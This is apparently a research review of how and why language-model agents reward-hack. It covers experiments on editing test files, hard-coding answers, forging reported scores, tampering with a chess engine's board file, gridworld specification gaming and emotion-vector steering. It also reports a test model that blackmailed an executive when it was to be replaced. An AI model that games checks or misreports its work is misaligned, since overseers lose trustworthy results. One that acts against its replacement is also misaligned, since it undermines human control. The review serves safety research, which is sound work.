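Reward can produce shortcuts in systems that have never seen human writing. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average. Strictly, this was specification gaming and not cheating, but the agent learned the shortcut with no human pattern to copy.

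The boat agent began by pressing controls more or less at random, so it was bound to find something odd, but a language model doesn't edit test files at random. The update rule multiplies a strategy's current share, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero however much reward it would have earned. Rad and colleagues derive the same barrier for GRPO.

A language model probably gives almost every action some tiny probability, but that may not be enough for training to reinforce a cheat. Under the rule, a cheat that starts at one in a million should reach 50% after about 154 steps. But training can't reward a cheat until it appears in a response. DeepSeek's training sampled 512 responses per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. At that rate, a one-in-a-million cheat would appear about five times in the whole run.

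Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested how much the starting rate matters. Their models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. Each model could rewrite two files, one with the puzzle and one with the test. It could solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or make the test accept any answer. The training reward depended almost entirely on the test, while a separate check against the original puzzle recorded whether the model had solved it.

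Eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the loophole was available throughout.

The researchers then trained the honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the cheats that o4-mini had sometimes produced when it couldn't find an answer, which made up about 1.2% of the total. After this training the models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate of two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, above 96%. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles by the end.

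Fewer than 200 examples of cheating among thousands determined whether a model solved the puzzles or rewrote the test. The kind of cheating also varied with the model's starting point. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been prepared with such examples, nearly always overrode the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without any examples, never touched the test file and instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

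Other results fit less well with the simple rule, in which a lower starting rate delays cheating but doesn't limit it. Llama 3.2 3B followed the rule when Khalifa and colleagues varied the proportion of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. It reached a cheating rate of about 80% with either 5% or 20% cheats, but took longer with 5%. Qwen2.5-3B, however, levelled off at about 19% with 5% cheats and at roughly 50% with higher proportions. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, even after the original preparation. The researchers suggest that its earlier training may be the reason, but they didn't test this.

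### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Puzzles with a built-in loophole show that the mechanism works. It is harder to establish whether this mechanism explains cheating by commercial agents, because their developers rarely publish what they rewarded in training. Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark approaches the question by comparing finished models that developers trained in different ways.

Every task in the benchmark has an honest solution, unlike those in ImpossibleBench. The four families of six-step tasks are building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing records from scattered files. The agent gets a command line, Python and instructions that don't mention cheating or evaluation. The shortcuts resemble those found in careless test set-ups, such as a file of precomputed answers next to the logs, or a scoring script that the agent can edit.

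In one task, the agent had to pick out certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 used two commands to list the folder, find an index that belonged to the grader and copy the answers from it. In another task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never loaded the classifier, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file.

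Inventing the scores was clearly cheating, but copying from the index is more debatable. The instructions didn't forbid it, though an agent could reasonably tell that the task was to search the log. Thaman's program labelled both as exploits by applying fixed rules to the record of commands and file changes. He checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs by hand, and found three doubtful cases among the flagged runs and no missed exploits among the unflagged ones.

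The 13 models exploited the set-up at rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% of runs for R1-Zero. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o did so in 0.9% of runs, while the reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with much more reinforcement learning, ranged from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3. These are all older models, so the comparison between them matters more now than the rates.

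The most relevant comparison for the optimization account is between DeepSeek-V3, with an exploit rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero. Thaman's confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored runs per model, which would mean about two runs with exploits for V3 and about 38 for R1-Zero. Chance can't explain a gap that wide. The breakdown by task family is less trustworthy, because it puts V3 between 0.4% and 0.8% in all four families, yet each family has so few runs that a single exploit would exceed 1%.

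### What separates the two DeepSeek models

Both V3 and R1-Zero were trained with reinforcement learning, although Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on fine-tuning (training on example responses) and R1-Zero's as reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reinforcement learning stage that used GRPO, as R1-Zero's training did, and rewarded V3's solutions to programming problems for passing test cases. DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, including reasoning it had generated with an internal version of R1 and filtered for quality.

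R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning first. It was rewarded only for correct answers and for using the required format. It wasn't trained on example dialogues or human preferences, so its only persona training came from a template that introduced each question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

The gap between 0.6% and 13.9% therefore has two possible explanations. Reward may have strengthened shortcuts in R1-Zero, which fits the optimization account. Alternatively, V3's fine-tuning may have taught it to act like a conscientious assistant, while R1-Zero kept more of the pretrained model's habits. This fits the script account, because those habits come from text. Running the shared pretrained model through the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but it wasn't among the 13 models tested.

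Another difficulty for the reward explanation is that training probably never rewarded R1-Zero for forging an intermediate file, which is the sort of thing it did in the benchmark. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a program compared the model's mathematical answers with known solutions and ran its code against prepared tests. The model answered each question in one long response, with no folders to search and no scoring script to edit. DeepSeek also avoided using another model as the judge, because models tend to learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training. For the reward explanation to hold, R1-Zero would have had to learn something more general, such as producing whatever a check accepts.

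Models can carry cheating over from one task to another. After Khalifa and colleagues trained models on the number puzzles, they tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models had learned to override a test file in training, but on HumanEval they hard-coded expected answers, so they had learned something broader than one trick. But those models had earned reward for cheating thousands of times, and there is no evidence that R1-Zero had.

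Thaman finds that, at every company he could compare, the model that relies more on reinforcement learning cheats more. The Anthropic comparison is harder to interpret, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a cheating rate of 3.9%, is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a rate of zero. Developers generally increased this kind of training during 2025, so the model that cheated less may have had more of it. What a company rewards and what else it trains for seem to matter at least as much as how much reinforcement learning it does.

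### Training with and without rewarded cheating

The optimization account's central claim is that a model should cheat far less if its reinforcement learning contains no loopholes. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) come close to testing this claim in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They worked with GPT-OSS-20B and mainly wanted to know whether a model with firmly trained principles would resist a reward for breaking them.

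The researchers first used a written constitution with five rules to give the model a character. The rules included never gaming an evaluation, favouring America, and preferring six listed cheeses. The cheese rule made it easy to measure whether the training had worked, and it had, since the models almost always chose a listed cheese. In the "assigned rules" version, the constitution told the model to follow the rules because they were its rules. The "value-grounded" version derived the other rules from the one about America, so it would, for example, give the model a reason to be honest beyond the rule against gaming.

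The researchers then trained the models on agentic programming tasks with exploitable tests. Training ran for 50 steps, each with 40 tasks and eight episodes per task. In some tasks, the agent could see and edit the test cases. The researchers measured cheating on the impossible LiveCodeBench puzzles from ImpossibleBench, using the strict instructions.

GPT-OSS-20B with no added character went from cheating on 3% of the puzzles to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, reaching 52% with assigned rules and 13% with value-grounded rules. Adding questions about the constitution and rewarding answers that followed it didn't reduce cheating on the programming tasks.

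For comparison, the researchers gave both character-trained models 50 steps of ordinary bug-fixing practice, in which the program restored the original tests before grading. Afterwards, the assigned-rules model still cheated on 0.5% of the puzzles, while the value-grounded model's rate rose to 6.4%. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, ordinary practice reduced cheating in both models.

The assigned-rules model's difference, 0.5% against 52%, is large, as the optimization account predicts. The value-grounded model's difference, 6.4% against 13%, is much less decisive. The ordinary practice also used different tasks rather than the same ones with the loopholes closed, and the researchers ran it only once per model. Still, this is better evidence about cause than the DeepSeek pair, because each model's two versions started from the same weights and Khursheed and colleagues knew which training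 had rewarded cheating.

The gap between the two kinds of model, 52% versus 13%, is no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same training, so Khursheed and colleagues don't conclude that a model resists temptation better when it has a deeper reason for its rules. The 52% averages only two runs, because the researchers excluded a third whose output was faulty, and the 13% averages three. The researchers also trained each character only once.

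Repeated runs might differ so much because cheating grows slowly while it is rare and then very quickly, so a small delay early on makes a large difference later. In the worked example, when one run's cheating rate has reached 52%, the rate in a run just 20 steps behind is only 15%. If training stopped at that moment, one model could look corrupt and the other fairly principled, even though both were on their way to constant cheating. Whether this happened in the repeated runs is unknown, but a single measurement at step 50 can't rule it out.

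Character training had some lasting effect on tasks that weren't part of the reinforcement learning. After all the models had earned rewards for cheating in code, the character-trained ones cheated about half as often as GPT-OSS-20B on a set of written tasks with gameable scoring, such as a thank-you note graded by how many grateful phrases it contains.

In a parallel experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests that the researchers had reworded as mathematics problems. By the end of training, the character-trained models were giving harmful answers about as often as GPT-OSS-20B. In 92% of those answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The figure for GPT-OSS-20B was 34%. The models with extra rules made more excuses and, as in Howe and Carroll's experiment, did so without any build-up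 of failures.

### What should make cheating rise or fall

If the optimization account is right, models should cheat less when cheating earns less reward. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward each time a program detected cheating during training. Larger penalties reduced cheating more, and the effect carried over to HumanEval, where the largest penalty reduced cheating from 38% to 15%.

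A cheat that loses 0.75 to the penalty still earns 0.25. That is less than a model earns on average from honest work if it can solve most of the puzzles, but more if honest work passes only 10% of the time. On much harder tasks, the same penalty should therefore slow the spread of cheating but not stop it. Thaman's finding that exploits became more common on harder versions of his tasks fits this prediction, though he measured finished models, not how their behavior changed during training.

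Cheating should also depend on whether detection has ever reduced the reward. If a check catches one kind of cheat and misses another, training should shift the model toward the kind it misses. Warning a trained agent in its prompt that someone will review its work should make little difference, unless such warnings came with lower rewards for cheating in training or the agent learned to heed them in some other way.

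This account differs most clearly from the script account in what it predicts about emotional wording. A failure message can affect a reward-trained agent because it indicates that honest work isn't succeeding, but the tone of the message shouldn't matter. Seven failures in a neutral log should lead to as much cheating as seven failures described with growing despair. Ozer and Nti gave their agents a failure history that combined repeated failure with criticism, so the higher cheating rate that followed doesn't show which account is right. A small effect of tone wouldn't refute the reward account, since almost any change in wording shifts a language model's behaviour a little. But a large and consistent rise in cheating with more desperate wording, with the number of failures held fixed, would be strong evidence against it.

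Finally, cheating should grow with training wherever the model already sometimes uses a loophole. More reinforcement learning alone shouldn't increase it, but the bug-fixing practice with protected tests only partly supports this prediction. Cheating on the impossible tasks mostly fell or stayed the same, but the value-grounded model's rate on the puzzles rose to 6.4%, and the assigned-rules model's rate on the written tasks with gameable scoring rose from 23% to 30%. These rises may be noise, since each comes from a single training run, or rewarding results may encourage some cheating even when the tests are sound.

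None of this explains where the first cheats come from. In the number puzzles, most of the models that cheated had learned from o4-mini's examples, but two started without any. Reward can reinforce a cheat only after a model has produced it, so those two models' first cheats must have come from earlier training.

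## Do models cheat when nothing has rewarded them for it?

According to the script account, a model's first cheats come from human text. The optimization account doesn't require a particular source, because training can reinforce any occasional odd attempt.

Experiments on this question use three kinds of model. A base model has had only pretraining. A demonstration-trained model has also learned from example replies, but not from rewards for results. A finished commercial model has usually had outcome-based reinforcement learning as well, so if it cheats in response to an ordinary prompt, its developers may have rewarded cheating during training, even though the testers didn't. Only tests of base and demonstration-trained models therefore address the question directly, but most reports of spontaneous cheating are about finished models. Even DeepSeek-V3, which had a low cheating rate of 0.6%,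 was trained with rewards for passing tests.

### Base models

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues. They gave pretrained models office-style tasks that slightly invited cheating, such as listing donors for a campaign when only the number and wealth of the donors counted. The prompt included examples of honest work and a statement that nobody would oversee the model's scratchpad. A base version of Claude Haiku met the criteria for reward hacking in 4.1% of responses, and the largest of the other pretrained models did so in 4.7%.

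Those criteria were loose. One task asked for a description of an artwork using as many abstract art terms as possible, and the criterion was whether the model had used overly complex or pretentious language, which an honest model could easily do. Reasoning about how to maximise reward was much rarer, at 0.1% for Haiku and 0.5% for the largest model.

A second test was closer to what coding agents do. The researchers first gave Haiku some reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. They then gave it Python problems and showed it the grading code, with comments explaining that a submission could overwrite the test function. Haiku tried this in 0.02% of cases and never succeeded. But the problems were easy and Haiku had no run of failures beforehand, and on the script account, such failures lead to cheating. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the same model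 would do on its eighth attempt at an impossible task.

Hu and colleagues mainly tested whether reading about reward hacking changes how often a model does it. They trained the base models further on documents about a fictional Claude that either often reward hacks or never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. Haiku's rate on the office tasks rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. Attempts to overwrite the tests rose to 0.09% with the first set, and a few succeeded, but later training that was more realistic nearly eliminated them.

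*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar effect on misbehaviour more broadly. Text about misaligned AI in the pretraining data can make the final model less aligned, and extra text about well-behaved AI makes it more aligned. A base model's starting rate of misbehaviour therefore depends partly on what people have written about AI systems. The model learns this from text, but it isn't copying the human pattern of failing, getting frustrated and making excuses.

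### Models trained on demonstrations

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) chose two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, because both had learned to follow instructions before reinforcement learning on checkable results became standard. They trained the models on medium and hard programming problems, with a loophole that let a submission replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt never suggested using the loophole.

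A large share of the responses rewrote the test function from the first training step, before reward could have taught the models anything. But the rewritten functions contained genuine checks, and most of them failed because the model's own solution couldn't pass them. The models probably weren't rewriting the tests to cheat, so the early rewrites aren't strong evidence that they were inclined to cheat before training.

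Some of the early "attempts" in Wu and Tang's experiment may have been honest. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used a very similar set-up, in which the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but never showed the function. A model could reasonably conclude that it was supposed to write one. Wu and Tang's test function had the same name, so some of their models may have drawn the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues tried to allow for this by ignoring harmless test functions, but they still counted a response as a hack if its own tests passed and its solution was wrong, a definition that includes honest attempts with buggy code and weak tests.

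After about 10 training steps, Wu and Tang's models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they started rewriting the tests again, and this time the cheating was unmistakable, because they replaced the checks with print statements so that any solution passed. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of its responses and Llama in 78.9%. When the researchers trained the same models without the loophole and opened it only afterwards, Phi-4-mini cheated in 2.5% of its responses and Llama in 1.9%.

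Khalifa and colleagues found this pattern with number puzzles, where models that had seen a few cheats among their demonstrations still almost never cheated until reinforcement learning began. Results were similar on ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen3-8B's solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% had hard-coded answers after the demonstrations and 17% did after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. A language model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human labellers ranged from moderate to substantial, so a good many of the 3% could be labelling mistakes.

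### Finished models in gridworlds

In 2017, researchers published the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid-based games for testing whether an agent does what its designer wants. Some of them keep two scores. The visible score is the reward a learning agent would receive, and the hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned nine of these games into text and gave them to four finished models. Each model played 100 episodes of every game, with up to 50 moves per episode. It saw the grid as characters, along with its own symbol, the four possible moves and its last few steps.

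Five of the games have a visible score and a separate hidden one. In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden square, and crossing it lowers the visible score only if a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box and may leave it where it can't be retrieved. Boat Race rewards passing arrows on a track, so an agent can collect points by going back and forth over one arrow. In Safe Interruptibility, the agent should not avoid or disable an off-switch.

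| Game (visible / hidden score) | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Sokoban | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
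| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming appears in these models without any training on the task. The gaps in the first three games are real, but it's doubtful that they show gaming. The prompts never mentioned a goal, a reward or a rule, so the models had no score to maximise or instruction to exploit. In Absent Supervisor, they preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. The gap arises because the game's two scores penalise that path differently, and a model with no concept of supervision would produce the same gap. Preferring the short path isn't cheating, because nothing indicated to the models that it was unwanted.

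In the last two games, all four models have a higher hidden score than visible score. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth over an arrow in Boat Race, but its visible score was also lower than that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. Good behaviour could also be accidental. In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the off-switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

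To test whether the missing goal explained the poor results, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, but the Thinking version reached 48.4 without being told. They take this to mean that vague instructions aren't the main problem. But the remaining gap could just as well come from a lack of skill, since the visible score was also poor, at 6.8.

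The second half of the study is more informative because it trained models on the visible score. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, started near the bottom on both scores. After training on Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model had a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. In Boat Race, both learned to go back and forth over an arrow, which raised the visible score to about 22 and left the hidden score near zero. Neither credit for individual steps, a longer history, nor a bonus for varied output prevented this. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor.

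This shows that reward can lock in a shortcut, as the optimization account predicts. It doesn't show that the models lacked the tendency before training, because a model that can't reach the goal by any path can't take the shortcut to it. The trained models also had a gap of about 15 points in Absent Supervisor, roughly the same as the finished models had without training on the game, probably because all of them just took the short path.

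### Chess against an unbeatable engine

In 2025, Palisade Research asked models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them, and gave them command-line access to the machine running the game. The only realistic way to win was to tamper with the game, for example by editing the file that stored the position. Other researchers later repeated the test with different wording and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the transcripts. The results are now dated, but they show how much the models' behavior depended on the prompt.

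| Games with attempted tampering | Palisade, ordinary prompt | Re-test, ordinary prompt | Re-test, "Please don't cheat" | Re-test, "win at all costs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88% | 72% | 12% | 76% |
| o1-preview | 36% | 16% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | not tested | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's o3 and o1-preview cheated without any encouragement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only when told to win at all costs, and then rarely. Claude Opus 4 never tried, though under that prompt it considered or hinted at tampering in 27% of games. (The two tests used different versions of o1-preview, which may explain part of the difference in its rates.)

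The frustration explanation fits o3 poorly. In one transcript, o3 looked through the game's files and decided to search for loopholes before seriously trying to win by playing, although the prompt had asked it not to cheat. Telling o3 to win at all costs also made hardly any difference (76% against 72%). The researchers who ran the re-test suggest that large amounts of automatically graded training may lead a model to act as though every prompt told it to win at all costs.

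Later work makes this more plausible. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers used rewards to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on programming tasks with loopholes. The trained models then cheated in Palisade's chess test as well. So a model can cheat at chess because of rewards it received for code. Unprompted cheating by a finished model is therefore weak evidence that it would have cheated without rewards.

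### Can't or won't?

A low rate of cheating could mean that a model doesn't look for shortcuts or that it can't find them. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, separates the two by asking some models outright to look for exploits. The group assembled about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the program that checks the answers. Some flaws were trivial, such as accepting any solution that contained a certain comment. Each problem description included a disguised hint from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

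The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but the same examples had made only GPT-OSS inclined to do it without being asked.

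EleutherAI also tried many variations of reinforcement learning on the 8B and 14B Qwen models, which learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that a weak checker had missed. These experiments don't measure cheating in the absence of rewards, since they started from finished models, but they do show that knowing an exploit and being offered a reward for it may not be enough to make a model learn to use it.

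### Literal readings and plain search

Some cheating can happen even if an agent hasn't learned it from human text or been rewarded for shortcuts. The agent reaches the goal it was given in a way that the instruction's wording allows. Palisade told the agent that its task was to win, but not that it had to win by playing better chess. Editing the board position therefore counts if the instruction is taken literally.

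Some evidence supports this explanation. Gabor and colleagues found far more reward hacking on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones in all three commercial agents they tested. Telling o3 "Please don't cheat" cut its rate of tampering at chess from 72% to 12%, as we'd expect if it often tampered because it read "win" loosely. But we'd also expect that drop if tampering were a habit learned in training that a direct instruction could override.

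An agent can also read an instruction literally on purpose, even when it understands what the user wanted. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) points out that to exploit a loophole, an agent must represent its own goal, infer the other party's, and notice both the conflict between them and the ambiguity in the instruction. In the paper's experiments, models given system instructions that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request tended to pick the reading that suited the system instructions.

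Finished models often do realise that users don't want them to cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the models that cheated on its tasks showed that they knew this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and 57.1% of the verdicts on their final solutions were that the agent had hacked. A prompt that stated the rule for a valid solution lowered this by only 6.2 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points *more* with the rule than without it. If models cheated only because their instructions were ambiguous, stating the rule should have helped far more. The rule may have helped so little partly because hacking was most common where the training and test data overlapped, and an agent could benefit from an overlap without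 noticing it. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, where the conflict was easy to see, one clarifying sentence ended the cheating.

Search can produce the same result without any misreading. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, has language models propose changes, scores the results and builds on the best. The language models get no training on the target problem, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains. Even so, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the programs that checked its mathematics. For example, a checker might test only certain points for a condition that should hold everywhere.

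In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, to find a program that decides which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space runs out. One proposed change sorted the entries but left out the step that cut the list to the allowed length, so the program kept everything. It scored well because the evaluator never checked the length.

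A programmer could easily make that slip. The search kept it because it raised the score, which required no intent to take a shortcut. Choosing among finished answers can have a similar effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses methods that generate many answers and favour those that an imperfect scorer rates highly. Beyond a certain point, favouring them more strongly raises the score but lowers true quality, even though the model's weights never change.

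A coding agent that keeps trying things until the tests pass is also searching, on a small scale. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models that played a word game with the solution accessible often needed several games to discover it, and two others never used it. But repeated submissions can't explain most of the cheating on ImpossibleBench, which occurred even when agents could submit only once.

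### What a starting rate shows

The script account implies that base models sometimes cheat, which is consistent with a rate of 4% on loosely judged office tasks or 0.02% for overwriting tests. Neither rate shows that the models were following a human pattern of frustration. The same rates could result from honest misunderstandings, a criterion that counts innocent work as cheating, or patterns learned from text about misbehaving AI. A rate of zero on easy problems wouldn't refute the account, because easy problems wouldn't trigger the script.

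The optimization account also needs a starting rate above zero, so finding one doesn't count against it. It only rules out the extreme view that models never cheat until someone rewards them for it. Even a tiny rate can be enough. In the worked example of the previous section, a cheat that began at 0.02% instead of 1% would take about 95 training steps to reach half of all episodes, instead of 51. (This assumes that the cheat works when the model tries it, which Haiku's attempts never did.)

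A model's starting rate of cheating also doesn't determine how quickly cheating takes over. Deng and colleagues ran 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes and recorded when at least half of the responses were hacks. Some models with a higher starting rate took longer to reach that point. Generating more responses per problem could make it come sooner, probably because a rare hack was more likely to appear and earn a reward. Starting with the easy problems also tended to bring it forward, while four orderings that the researchers picked with the help of a simulation delayed it by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary orderings.

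None of these experiments measured whether a base model cheats more often as failures accumulate in its context, which would be a better test of the script account.

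## Do frustration-like internal states cause cheating?

Researchers can increase or decrease cheating in some models by changing a frustration-like state inside them. They have done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. These experiments are the best evidence so far for the script account, because they change the state itself instead of relying on what a model writes about its situation. It is much less clear how much cheating the state explains without this intervention, or whether models learned the link between the state and cheating from text or from reward in training.

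### How researchers find and change an internal state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every word or piece of a word has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers use in their calculations. The list can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, where many concepts correspond roughly to a direction.

To find the direction for desperation, Anthropic's researchers averaged Sonnet 4.5's activations on stories about desperate characters and subtracted the average on stories about the other emotions, as Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains. The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as ordinary grammar. Let v be the resulting direction, scaled to a length of 1, and let h be an activation with length ‖h‖. Then

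p = (h · v) / ‖h‖

measures how strongly the state is present. Steering means adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

The dose, α, sets the size of the push. At α = 0.25 the push is a quarter as long as the activation, and a negative α reverses its direction. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the push. In the running example, a researcher could measure p after each of the agent's seven failures, then rerun the eighth attempt with a negative α and see whether the agent still edits the test.

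Desperate characters tend to face deadlines, danger and repeated failure, so a "desperate" direction derived from stories about them may partly track those situations. The same emotion patterns are also used for the user, the assistant and fictional people, as Williams points out. Anthropic found that when Claude writes a story, the patterns temporarily follow the character's emotions.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, conclude that Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts, not emotions. When people are afraid, their attention narrows and they decide faster, and Anthropic didn't show a comparable change in Claude. This is a fair objection to the claim that a model has emotions, but it weakens the script account only slightly, because that account requires only that the model represent emotion concepts.

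### Desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In one of Anthropic's coding tasks, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and it submitted a fast shortcut that worked for those lists but not for lists in general. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. Once the shortcut passed the tests, the pattern subsided.

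This sequence alone doesn't show that desperation caused the cheating, because failures could both strengthen the "desperate" pattern and separately lead to cheating. So the researchers steered the model on a set of similar tasks. Adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating, and adding the "calm" direction reduced it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect as an increase from 5% to 70%.

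When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated and was visibly agitated. It wrote outbursts in capital letters, questions about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrations when the tests passed. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, even in runs where the reasoning stayed composed. The state can therefore affect whether the model cheats without producing the visible agitation a person would show, which is odd if the model is simply replaying a familiar kind of scene from human text.

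If an emotion-like state causes cheating, it is probably something more specific than unpleasantness, because misbehaviour doesn't rise with every unpleasant emotion. Anthropic also tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" or subtracting "nervous" raised that rate, but Williams notes that adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered it. Adding a moderate amount of "angry" also raised the rate, while a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair for blackmail.

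### A direction for tasks that go badly

Stories about desperate people may include cheating. A direction built from such stories could affect cheating because it partly represents cheating itself. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues avoided this problem by building a direction from stories with no cheating in them.

The researchers chose 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano, merging computer code and reviving a sourdough starter. Three models (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B) wrote short stories about someone partway through one of these tasks, with the work going well or badly. The instructions banned emotional language and any statement of how the work was going, so a reader had to infer it from details such as a fix that broke something else. The researchers took the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of story as a direction representing "task badness".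 They also removed from this direction the main patterns found in neutral conversations.

To check what the direction tracked, they showed each model a failed test result, followed by a sentence saying how many failures there had been so far and how many seconds the test had taken. Raising the number of failures from 1 to 20 strengthened the state, though the effect levelled off at around ten. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect, so the direction wasn't just responding to larger numbers.

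The researchers then measured the state in Qwen as it worked on ImpossibleBench tasks, comparing 48 runs in which it cheated with 48 in which it failed honestly. Over the ten turns before the first edit to a test, p rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% in the cheating runs, but by only 0.2 percentage points in the honest ones. The two groups separated about five turns before the edit. In the cheating runs, p peaked at 6.5% just after the edit and dropped to 0.8% by the end, close to its level on solvable tasks. In the honest runs, where the failure messages never stopped, it ended at 5.6%.

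No particular level of the state led to cheating, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the other runs cheated. The rise within a run was a more useful signal, though far from a reliable one. If you picked one cheating run and one honest run at random, the cheating run would have the larger rise 77% of the time. Part of this difference may reflect what the model was writing about, because the researchers averaged their measurement of the state over the text of each turn, and an agent close to giving up on honest fixes is likely to write more about being stuck.

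### Turning the state up and down

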